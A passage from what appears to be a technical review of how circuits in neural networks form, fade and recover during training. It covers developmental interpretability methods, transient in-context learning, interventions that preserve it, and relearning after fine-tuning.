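For example, ablations of Singh and colleagues' finished character network showed that layer 1 prepares the labels in the context so that layer 2 can copy one. The ablations could not show why the network uses two layers for a strategy that a one-layer transformer learned equally well.

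Predicting what further training will do is even harder. An analysis of the 2022 Omniglot network at step 500,000 would have found a working in-context ability and no sign that it would fade. In Singh and colleagues' toy model, the in-context strategy looks almost the same at its peak whether or not it will last. In principle, the weights, the optimizer state and the remaining data determine the rest of training. But a description of a circuit leaves out how the loss would respond to changes in the weights, and that response drives training.

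### The case for studying development

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient, that researchers should explain a structure by looking at how it developed. Her title refers to the habit of explaining a model from its final state alone. Someone who finds an orderly pattern in a finished network is tempted to assume that the network needs it. Saphra takes several other possibilities from evolutionary biology:

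- The pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have lost the function it once had.
- It may be a side effect of training that never had a function.
- A later structure may have depended on it, as complex eyes depended on an earlier sensitivity to light.
- It may have competed with another structure and kept it weak.

Interventions on the finished model do not always distinguish between these possibilities. They put the network into states that did not occur in training, and its behaviour may break down for that reason alone.

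In one of Saphra's examples, words that are close together in a sentence's syntax tree also have similar representations in some language models. The model may be building phrases hierarchically, or such words may often occur together, like "football" and "match". She finds the hierarchical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn local patterns first, and learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

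She met the same problem in her own work. Her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The worse cluster might have contained only slower runs that would later join the better one. Intermediate checkpoints showed that some runs did move to the better cluster, but the models most central to either cluster became more firmly part of it.

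A defender of analysing only the finished model can reply that present causes are enough to explain present behaviour. Two networks with identical weights give identical outputs, however they were trained. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the field as the search for the causal mechanisms underlying a model's behaviour, and a finished model's mechanisms are all in its weights. If an ablation is misleading, the remedy is a better test of the same model. Training history can also mislead, because a component's role may change. The layer 1 heads in the character network attended to the previous token earlier in training, and anyone who assumed they still did would misunderstand the final strategy.

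Saphra accepts part of this. She agrees that a finished model can support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property. She also agrees that causal claims need interventions as well as observation.

The reply is correct about what determines the output, but it does not explain why the structure exists. It also depends on researchers being able to test the finished model thoroughly, which they rarely can. When they can't, earlier checkpoints provide extra evidence about the finished model. For instance, a checkpoint from just before a structure formed shows what the network could do without it, in a state that training actually produced. Other parts of the network will also have changed since then, so this comparison can supplement an ablation but not replace it.

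### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested a structure's role by changing how it developed in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Some attention heads in a trained BERT attend mainly to a word's syntactic neighbours, such as the verb that a noun is the object of. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by using the model's attention to predict each sentence's grammatical structure and scoring the prediction against the correct structure.

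The study measured grammatical ability itself with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. The model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, the training loss fell steeply. Syntactic attention formed abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off, and accuracy on BLiMP began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards. To test whether the attention was a cause of the later improvement, Chen and colleagues trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

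λ × (total attention between syntactic neighbours)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
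| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Using a penalty to suppress syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sharp rise in grammatical ability, so syntactic attention, or something else the penalty removed, helps these models learn grammar. The penalty is not specific to syntax, because a word's syntactic neighbours are often the words beside it. Chen and colleagues note that suppression encourages the model to use the whole sequence without regard to distance.

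Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training but left the model with the highest loss at step 100,000. When Chen and colleagues suppressed it, the loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, earlier than any such drop in the ordinary model. They infer that the model has an alternative strategy, which syntactic attention normally holds back.

The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it stopped. After 3,000 steps of suppression, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the final loss was slightly lower. That advantage was no longer statistically significant after longer training. Models did worst when suppression stopped while the alternative strategy was forming. When it stopped even later, syntactic attention did not rise sharply.

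Earlier evidence that BERT needs syntactic attention came from finished models, where removing the syntactic heads does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Suppose that a head adds 5 to a logit, and that a later component that developed alongside it subtracts 5. The two cancel out, but removing only the head changes the logit by 5. A head that the model no longer needs can therefore look essential. The opposite error occurs when backup components take over for a removed head, which can make a head that the model uses look unimportant. Chen and colleagues also found that, across random seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not more capable.

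Suppressing a structure during training tests whether the network needs it to learn an ability, while ablating it after training tests whether the network still needs it to use that ability. The results can differ because a network may need a structure only while it is learning. Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention during BERT's training, so their experiments do not show how much the finished model relies on it. They acknowledge that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the abilities involved.

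Syntactic attention remains after it forms, so it is not a transient circuit, but researchers can apply the same two tests to circuits that disappear. For example, Singh and colleagues blocked previous-token attention throughout training and found that the final strategy did not depend on the circuit that normally came before it.

### What happens between checkpoints

Developmental studies can examine a model only at the points in training when someone saved its weights. The models in *Pythia* (2023) are unusually well suited to such studies because they were all trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data that preceded it. Even so, most of each model's 154 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens.

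A structure that lasts less than 1,000 steps can form and vanish between two of the later checkpoints. If it is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, the chance of catching it is easy to calculate:

| Duration of the structure | Chance that at least one checkpoint contains it | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 20% | 0% |
| 500 steps | 50% | 0% |
| 1,500 steps | 100% | 50% |
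| 2,000 steps or more | 100% | 100% |

A structure that appears at only one checkpoint is hard to interpret, because it could be a brief fluctuation. Checkpoints also give only approximate timing. For example, Pythia 1B's worst saved checkpoint on the naming task is step 1,000, but its true low point could be anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints at steps 512 and 2,000. Even if two checkpoints are similar, a structure could have disappeared and returned between them.

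Many studies use only some of the available checkpoints, which widens the gaps between them. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) examined 18 Pythia checkpoints, with none between steps 50,000 and 100,000, about a third of the training run. Much finer sampling is practical for small networks. Carroll and colleagues' checkpoints were about 68 steps apart on average.

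Researchers could fill a gap in Pythia's record by resuming training on the original data from a checkpoint and saving the weights more often. To repeat the run exactly, they would also need the optimizer's state at that checkpoint.

### Crosscoders trained across checkpoints

Even with enough checkpoints, researchers need a way to recognise the same structure in each of them. Training can rotate the direction in which a network represents a concept, so comparing individual neurons or directions may fail. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one shared list of features for several checkpoints. A feature is a pattern that is active on relatively few inputs, such as plural nouns. For each checkpoint *t*, the crosscoder approximates the network's activation on an input *x* as

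activation at *t* ≈ *f*₁(*x*)**d**₁(*t*) + *f*₂(*x*)**d**₂(*t*) + … + a constant

The number *fᵢ*(*x*) is the strength of feature *i* on input *x* and is shared by all the checkpoints. The vector **d**ᵢ(*t*) is the feature's direction at checkpoint *t*. Training the crosscoder penalises unnecessary features, so the length of **d**ᵢ(*t*) should be close to zero at checkpoints where the network lacks that feature. Researchers can follow a feature through training by plotting this length.

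Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied the method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were already present in the random initial weights and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions also rotated by almost 90 degrees at about that time.

Once formed, most features were present in more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. This suggests that language models retain much of what they learn, but the percentage is of checkpoints, not training steps. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, the first 7 percent of training, while the last eight are spaced nearly 14,000 steps apart. Late in training, a feature could easily form and disappear between two checkpoints without being detected.

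Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributed to subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first, then features for phrases like "near the desk". Three features took turns as the largest contributor. One marks compound subjects and phrases like "near the desk", and the other two mark where those phrases end. This resembles the turnover of attention heads in Pythia.

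Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when each feature affects behaviour. At each of three checkpoints, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the right verb form. They then divided the absolute value of each estimate by the sum of the three absolute values. The table gives the resulting shares for three features of Pythia 1B.

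| What activates the feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An analysis of the finished model would miss the feature for multi-word nouns, because its estimated effect appears only at the middle checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would also miss it, and would suggest that the feature for "woman" had mattered throughout.

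The shares do not show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature with effects of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 at the first, second and third checkpoints has shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the same as a feature that helps equally at the first and third and has no effect at the second. The shares would therefore hide the kind of reversal that Dahiya and Blondin found in the naming task. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that their gradient-based estimates of the effects do not guarantee a causal relationship, and that early features are harder to interpret.

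Crosscoders have two further weaknesses for studying transient circuits. They sometimes split one concept into several similar features, so a feature that seems to vanish may have been replaced by a near-duplicate. They also describe what a layer represents, not how the network computes it. If one attention head took over from another and produced the same representation, the crosscoder might show no change. Using more checkpoints would shorten the gaps between them, but Ge and colleagues note that the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

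### The complexity of a single head

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Carroll and colleagues estimated for whole networks, can also measure the complexity of one component. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated it for single attention heads by varying one head's weights and keeping all other weights fixed. They did this throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with 16 heads.

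The curves for induction heads differed from those for heads that memorise common word combinations. When the researchers grouped the curves automatically by shape, the groups matched the researchers' separate classification of the heads by function.

The LLC can also be measured on one kind of data. On text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains mostly simple word combinations, the LLC of several first-layer heads rose and later fell. This suggested that the heads had given up some simple combinations to do something else. Ablations supported this for one head, which mattered for one set of combinations at step 8,500 and for matching brackets by the end of training. Patching experiments then indicated that first-layer heads had begun to pass information to a second-layer head that closes nested brackets.

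The final weights alone would not reveal this reuse. The LLC showed Wang, Hoogland and colleagues where to look, but it gives only one number per head, so they needed ablation and patching to find out what had changed.

The estimates are uncertain. The theory assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true values for transformers, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the numbers. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampling method can produce plausible but wrong estimates without any visible sign. It reports that a modified method gives steadier curves and fails visibly when its steps are too large.

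Estimates for a head and a whole layer are also hard to compare. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) adjusted the sampling settings by hand for each type of component, so a difference between the two estimates may partly reflect the settings.

### Susceptibility maps

Researchers can track a circuit with an evaluator or an induction score only if they already know what they are looking for. Susceptibility maps can draw attention to structure that nobody has described yet. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) presents such maps for the same kind of two-layer model.

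A susceptibility describes how one head relates to one prediction, such as a closing bracket in a particular sentence. The researchers sample many small changes to the weights and check whether changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make this prediction less likely. If so, the susceptibility is negative and the head supports the prediction, while a positive value means the head works against it. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities. The researchers use a method called UMAP to draw tokens with similar susceptibilities close together.

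At step 9,000, tokens that repeat an earlier pattern were still mixed with the rest. By step 17,500 they had moved to one side of the map, because the induction circuit had formed and supported them while other heads tended to suppress them. Unexpectedly, spaces that follow many other spaces separated from the main body of tokens and later rejoined it as a "fin", ordered by the number of preceding spaces. This suggests that the model learned to count spaces, but Wang, Baker and colleagues could not explain how. The overall layout was similar in four training runs.

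A change in such a map is weak evidence that a circuit has formed or vanished. UMAP distorts distances, so two groups of tokens may appear to separate or merge even when the original 16 numbers have changed little. Wang, Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked the average susceptibilities directly, and checked that the group of spaces stayed separate under a different UMAP setting. How prominent the spaces are may also depend on how the tokenizer divides text.

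Their model had only 3 million parameters. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) later applied susceptibilities to Pythia 14M and found 510 interpretable groups of tokens, which remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. About half matched features that a separate method had found in Pythia 70M. These results support using susceptibilities in larger models. However, they come from finished models, so they do not test whether the method can detect a structure that disappears. The character network of Singh and colleagues would be a good test, because researchers already know which circuit it loses and when.

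## Can training be changed so that a transient solution persists?

In-context learning (ICL) and other general solutions fade in small transformers when training starts to favour a competing solution, usually one that stores labels or tasks in the weights. Researchers have tried to prevent this by penalising large weights, changing the training data, erasing stored associations and building the network's layers differently. More classes or a moderate Zipf skew also postpone ICL's decline but don't prevent it.

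### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation changes what training minimises to

prediction loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Singh and colleagues tried it in 2023 because it seems to help in grokking, where a general solution replaces a memorising one. If ICL needs smaller weights than in-weights learning (IWL), the penalty can make ICL the better solution overall, even if its predictions are slightly worse.

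As an invented example, suppose ICL has a prediction loss of 0.01 and squared weights that sum to 1,000, while IWL has a prediction loss of 0.001 and squared weights that sum to 1,500.

| λ | Total for ICL | Total for IWL | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 | IWL |
| 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.016 | IWL |
| 0.00005 | 0.060 | 0.076 | ICL |
| 0.01 | 10.01 | 15.00 | Neither |

In the last row, a network with weights near zero does better than both. It gives all 1,600 labels the same probability, so its loss is about 7.4.

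The 12-layer Omniglot network behaved similarly. As Singh and colleagues raised λ, ICL declined more gently, until it no longer declined at all within the training time they tested. IWL instead rose and then fell. They infer that ICL is the solution with smaller weights. When λ exceeded 0.0001, ICL faded again, but IWL never rose above zero, so memorisation had not replaced it. They attribute this to the strong penalty over-regularising the network.

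The networks that kept ICL had little or no IWL. That would be a serious loss in a language model, which has to recall facts as well as use its context. The value of 0.0001 also doesn't indicate what value would suit a language model, because developers of language models usually apply weight decay that shrinks the weights directly. With common optimisers, this has a different effect from a penalty inside the loss.

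### Where the competitor is stored

Singh and colleagues then penalised only one part of the network at a time. Penalising the attention layers did not stop ICL from fading. Penalising the MLP blocks reduced the fading, and so did penalising the image encoder, which trained together with the transformer.

This suggests that memorisation relies on large weights outside the attention layers. Earlier research found that MLP blocks store associations, which fits the first result. The encoder may help by giving drawings of the same character similar vectors, which would make their label easier to memorise. But the experiment shows only that memorisation depends on these weights, not that they store the labels.

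Where a network stores the associations also depends on its architecture. The two-layer network that Singh and colleagues analysed in 2025 had no MLP blocks, and its image encoder was frozen, yet in-context learning (ICL) still faded. Its attention heads held the associations. ICL and the strategy that competed with it both used the second layer, so a penalty on that layer would have affected both.

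These results help explain why weight decay removed ICL in Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, where the decay was stronger on attention than on the MLP. Whether a penalty protects ICL therefore depends on which strategy's weights it reduces more.

### Putting the same image in the context

Another approach is to make ICL as accurate as its competitor, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which made ICL persist in the toy model of Singh and colleagues. In the character task, ICL has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, and this match is never perfect. CIWL avoids this problem by matching the query to a label that never changes. The researchers therefore replaced the matching drawing in the context with the query image itself.

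Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising the labels was as hard as before and only ICL became easier. In the two-layer network, ICL persisted. Accuracy on the Flip evaluator, which swaps the two labels in the context, rose to 100 percent and stayed there, whereas in the original run it had ended at zero.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 12-layer setting from 2023, making all three context images from the query's class copies of the query. Accuracy on the Flip evaluator showed no sign of declining. The evidence is weaker here because ICL fades much more slowly in the larger network. Even in the comparison run with different drawings, ICL had not disappeared completely by the end.

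The ability that persists may also be narrower, because during training the network only has to match exact copies of a drawing, not different drawings of the same character. Testing the finished network on sequences with different drawings would show whether it can still match them. This may matter less for text, because a name is usually spelled the same way each time it appears.

### Making the training tasks harder to memorise

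Turnbull and Simon's regression experiments leave the context unchanged and change what there is to memorise. In their kernel theory, memorisation depends on features of the training tasks that are finer than their mean and spread, so removing those features should delay memorisation even if the number of tasks stays the same.

A small set of tasks can closely resemble a normal distribution. Suppose each task is a single slope. Two tasks with slopes −1 and +1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like the standard normal distribution, but their fourth powers average 1 instead of 3. Six tasks with slopes −√3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and √3 have the same mean and variance, and their fourth powers do average 3. These slopes first differ from the normal distribution in their sixth powers, which average 9 instead of 15.

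Turnbull and Simon did something similar with 256 tasks of eight slopes each. They optimised 128 tasks and added the negative of each, which removes skewness and all other odd-order features. They then adjusted the tasks to reduce or remove the excess kurtosis, which measures how far the fourth powers differ from those of a normal distribution.

In one experiment, 12-layer transformers were trained without weight decay for 300,000 steps, or about 19 million sequences, on training sets that differed in kurtosis. Lower kurtosis delayed memorisation, and with almost no kurtosis the network was still generalising at the end of training.

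The tasks still differ from a normal distribution in higher-order features, so the theory predicts that memorisation would eventually begin. Until then, the network's loss on its training tasks is higher than it could be if the network memorised them. The method also requires full control over the tasks. In regression, a task is a list of numbers that researchers can adjust freely, but nobody has an equivalent list for the tasks in ordinary text.

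### Erasing what the network has stored

Researchers can also delete stored associations while training continues, as Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) did in *Dual Process Learning*. They studied what they call structural in-context learning, the ability to use the context even when it contains tokens the model has never seen. They found that this ability appears early in language model training and soon disappears.

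Active forgetting acts on the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. If training has stored information about a token in its embedding, the network can use that instead of the context. The researchers therefore replace all the embeddings with new random vectors at regular intervals and leave the other weights alone. Each reset makes any association that depended on the old vectors useless, but a circuit that compares tokens within the sequence can still work because it does not depend on which vector a token has.

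Structural in-context learning persisted with active forgetting, but the constant resets prevented the network from building lasting knowledge about individual tokens. Anand and colleagues therefore tried temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop early in training. The network could then memorise common tokens while still using the context for rare and unseen ones.

Temporary forgetting avoids the main drawback of L2 regularisation, which preserved ICL but weakened IWL. However, once the resets stop, nothing prevents further memorisation, so the balance between ICL and IWL may still depend on how long training continues.

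### Copying and reusing layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied two ways of building a deep network from fewer layers. A depth-grown network starts shallow. At set points in training, the researchers duplicate a block of its layers, and the copies then train independently. A looped network applies the same block several times in each forward pass, so the repetitions always share weights.

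Growth and looping might both protect ICL. Growth copies circuits that formed early, when the network was using its context, and looping lets the network apply such a circuit several times. Kapl and colleagues suggest this makes ICL harder to displace, but they present it only as a possible explanation.

On the all-bursty Omniglot task, they trained four kinds of network for 40 million steps, with four random seeds each and no weight decay.

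| Network | How it gets its depth | ICL compared with the ordinary 12-layer network | IWL compared with the ordinary 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | Four separate layers | Higher | Lower |
| Grown | 4 layers, then 8 at step 50,000 and 12 at step 100,000 | Higher | Lower |
| Looped | A block of 4 layers, applied three times | Higher | Much lower |

In-context learning (ICL) lasted better in the grown and looped networks than in the ordinary 12-layer one, but still declined gradually.

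The grown network was similar to the four-layer network in both ICL and IWL, so growth preserved no more ICL than using a shallow network from the start. This makes the result harder to interpret. The resemblance lasted, which is surprising because the grown network had 12 independent layers from step 100,000, only 0.25 percent of the way through training. Its shallow beginning seems to have affected which strategy it used for the rest of training.

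The looped network has only 4 separate transformer layers, compared with 12 in the ordinary network, so it may have less capacity to memorise. But limited capacity cannot fully explain the grown network's behaviour, because that network ends with as many weights as the ordinary one.

In a second experiment, the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only ICL worked. The shallow, grown and looped networks learned it sooner than the ordinary 12-layer network, though all came close to 100 percent accuracy within a million steps. This suggests that the designs also make ICL easier to learn.

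Kapl and colleagues also trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the grown 3-billion-parameter model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. Removing induction heads generally hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one, both in few-shot tasks and in predicting later tokens. This supports the idea that growth spreads early in-context circuits through the network.

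Both designs made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at predicting the first tokens of a document, when there is little context to use. The grown model made up for this later in the document and had a lower loss overall, but the looped model's loss stayed higher than the ordinary model's. These comparisons use only one training run per model. They also do not test whether ICL persists, because researchers cannot easily distinguish a model's use of context from its use of memorised information in ordinary text.

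### Stopping before the solution fades

The simplest intervention is to stop training while the general solution still works. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that this was the only effective way they had found to keep both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) in one network.

Early stopping normally ends training when the loss starts to rise on a validation set, a sample of data that the network does not train on. The rise indicates that the network is memorising its training examples. Early stopping of this kind would not work for transient ICL. In the 2023 experiments, almost every training sequence was new to the network, so a validation set from the same source would give much the same loss as the training data, and the training loss kept falling as ICL disappeared.

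Detecting when a strategy declines therefore requires a test that only that strategy can solve. In regression, the equivalent test uses sequences from new tasks, because new sequences from the training tasks would favour the memorising solution.

When to stop training also depends on which test is used. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy on swapped labels fell sooner than accuracy on the standard ICL test. A developer who wants a model to follow its context even when that contradicts what it has memorised would therefore have to stop earlier than one who only needs it to learn new labels. It also helps to track CIWL, the competing strategy, because its first signs appeared before ICL declined in the same experiments.

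Developers cannot set the stopping point in advance from results on other data. In the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues, for example, the best stopping point came later with more training tasks. Singh and colleagues saw a particular risk for small language models. Developers often train these models on far more text than would be most efficient, to make them as capable as possible for their size. If ICL fades gradually while the loss improves, developers may not notice.

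Even the best stopping point may not give the full general solution, but changing the training data can improve what early stopping preserves. With 16 examples and eight slopes, Turnbull and Simon's kernel machine recovers about 64 percent of a new task. If the training tasks have no skewness, it can learn one more useful term, which raises the share to about 85 percent.

In-context learning can return after it first declines, as it did in one of Singh and colleagues' small networks with MLP blocks. Developers can save checkpoints throughout a longer run and choose among them afterwards, but the extra training takes compute and they may not use its results.

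## Can a vanished circuit return under fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. If a circuit has faded but left some of its structure in the weights, fine-tuning on suitable data might restore the behaviour in far fewer steps than the network first took to learn it. The number of steps needed to restore the behaviour is called the relearning time.

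In the character networks, in-context learning (ICL) faded during a single training run on data that never changed. In most experiments on recovery, researchers instead teach a network a task, train it on other data until it fails at that task, and then try to bring the task back. Circuits disrupted by new data often return quickly, but there is much less evidence about circuits that faded while the data stayed the same.

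### Switching a network to data that allow in-context learning

The most direct evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who first trained a network on sequences that allow context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) but not ICL. They then continued training checkpoints from this run on the ordinary bursty data, where both strategies work. Early checkpoints developed ICL briefly before CIWL became dominant again, while late checkpoints kept using CIWL and never developed ICL.

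This suggests that ICL can emerge only while CIWL is incomplete. Once CIWL answers nearly every sequence correctly, little loss remains to train the layer 1 heads to attend to the previous token.

This result does not settle whether vanished ICL can return, because these networks had never learned ICL and so had no old circuit that could have left traces. A network from the ordinary run might behave differently. Layer 2 weights from the end of that run still helped another network learn ICL quickly, while those from the end of the CIWL-only run did not.

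The bursty data are also poorly suited to recovering ICL, because a network can solve them with CIWL alone. Sequences whose labels change every time would be better, because only ICL can solve them. Singh and colleagues' main experiments with such data start from new weights, in some cases with layer 2 copied from another network, rather than from a complete network that has lost ICL.

Such a network would probably relearn ICL quickly, because its layer 2 still works for ICL and only the embedding and layer 1 would have to change.

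### Circuits that new data disrupted

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) deliberately damaged a circuit in GPT-2 Small and then tried to restore it. They used the naming task, in which the model should end a sentence that contains both names with Mary rather than John, the repeated name. In the original model, name mover heads copy Mary to the output, S-inhibition heads steer them away from John, and negative name mover heads partly counteract the copying.

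The researchers fine-tuned the model on 6,360 sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, each sentence ended with the repeated name. After five epochs, the average logit difference in favour of the correct name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers had also reversed, suppressing it. In another dataset, each sentence ended with a random name that had not appeared earlier. Training on these sentences stopped the name movers from copying the correct name, and the S-inhibition heads began to steer them away from both names.

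Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the damaged models on correct sentences. Both models recovered, and the heads regained their former roles. One name mover, L9H9, copied the correct name more strongly than it had in the original model. In the two retrained models, the researchers traced circuits that accounted for 95 and 96 percent of the full models' performance. They found the same kind of recovery in the greater-than task, where the model must complete a span of years with a later year.

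It is less clear how much of the circuit had disappeared. In one example, after three epochs of training on random endings, the model still gave Mary the highest logit (21.70), just ahead of Elizabeth (21.40), a name that was not in the sentence. Longer training removed this preference. In the model trained on repeated names, the name movers still copied a name, but it was the wrong one, so retraining only had to switch them back to the correct name.

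Fine-tuning on correct sentences also strengthens the circuit in an undamaged model, so the strengthening of L9H9 is not evidence of memory either. Three epochs of this training raised GPT-2 Small's average logit difference from 3.55 to 11.56 and turned L10H10, which normally acts as a backup, into a regular name mover.

Circuits for recalling facts can change in a similar way. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on invented biographies and traced the circuits that recalled facts such as a person's city or employer. They then trained it on new biographies for ten epochs, and more than 60 percent of the edges (connections between components) in these circuits changed. The model forgot less when they periodically replaced a fixed share of the new data with original samples. They attribute this to circuit components reactivating and call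 the property "knowledge circuit elasticity".

This is weaker evidence of a return than the name suggests. Because the old samples appeared throughout the new training, they may have kept components in the circuit that would otherwise have dropped out. They also contained the old facts, so the model could learn them again. Ou and colleagues define a circuit as the 8,000 highest-scoring of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, so a small change in an edge's score can move it into or out of the circuit.

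### Recovery without retraining on the old task

If a lost behaviour returns without further training on it, the network must have kept something that supports it. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found such a return in Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They trained the model on several families of tool-using skills, one after another. When training moved from the second family to the third, success on the second fell to zero within ten steps under each of three training methods. But at one checkpoint that failed all 408 test requests, adding the names of the required skills to the requests raised success to 69.85 percent.

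The original Qwen3-8B, which had never learned these skills, scored zero when given the same names, but it reached 70.10 percent when the prompt also supplied the fields that the answer had to contain. The fine-tuned model may therefore have retained mostly knowledge of those fields and of the output format, and some of that knowledge could have come from training on the new skills. A model trained on the new skills but never on the old ones would be a closer comparison.

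The names also became less effective as training continued. Within the first 20 steps on the third family, success with the names fell from 77.45 to 58.82 percent under ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Under a method that gradually withdraws the written skill descriptions, it fell from 85.29 percent to zero. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model loses access to a skill before it loses the ability to carry it out.

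*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that access can even return without further training on the forgotten facts. The researchers trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with separate lists of possible answers for each group. For example, the two groups might come from different sets of cities. They then fine-tuned the network on facts about new people, using only answers from B's lists. Recall of the facts about A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. The facts about A never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from information still in the weights.

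For example, suppose that for someone from Boston, the network gives Boston a logit of 6, Denver 3 and Lyon 2, and only Lyon is on B's list. Early fine-tuning raises the logit of every city on B's list by 5, whoever the question is about. Lyon now has a logit of 7 and beats Boston, but Boston still beats Denver. Subtracting the shared change restores the right answer. Palit and colleagues did this with the real network by subtracting the average change in the logits for A's facts about each attribute. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

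The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a vector that identifies one person has length 1, and fine-tuning adds a shared shift of length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is then √10, or about 3.16, so rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the personal part to 0.32. Shrinking the personal parts helps at first, because those for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, those parts are useful and the shift weakens them. Training then reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again. In a simplified model without normalisation, the shift never shrank and the old facts stayed inaccessible.

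Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. The model recovered old facts when the new facts paired invented people with random answers, but not when the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers. They suggest that the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training never undoes it. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

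A shared shift is unlikely to explain why ICL faded in the character network, where the layer 1 heads changed what they attended to. But these results show that when a network fails a behavioural test for a long time, this does not prove that the circuit was erased, even if many more training steps do not bring the behaviour back.

### Relearning times before and after structure is lost

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how relearning changes as forgetting continues. They used an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. At each level, each of 24 symbols can expand into a pair of lower-level symbols in six ways, so four rounds of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. After a transformer had learned the whole grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol.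 They call the other three deleted rules.

The network soon stopped producing the deleted rules, whose share of its choices fell from about one half to nearly zero at every level. It could still interpret them, though. When a deleted rule appeared in the context, the network represented it almost the same way as a permitted rule for the same symbol and predicted the next token equally well. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

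The learning rate, η, helps explain the difference. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to η*t* after *t* steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is proportional to η√*t*. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 should make a steady change take 10 times as long and a random drift 100 times as long.

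The loss of behaviour followed the 1/η rule, while the loss of internal structure followed the 1/η² rule. This suggests that the fine-tuning data directly suppress the deleted rules, while accumulated noise in the weight updates slowly destroys the representations behind them. Pulling the weights back towards their original values slowed or prevented the loss of structure, and strong weight decay accelerated it. Neither intervention changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared.

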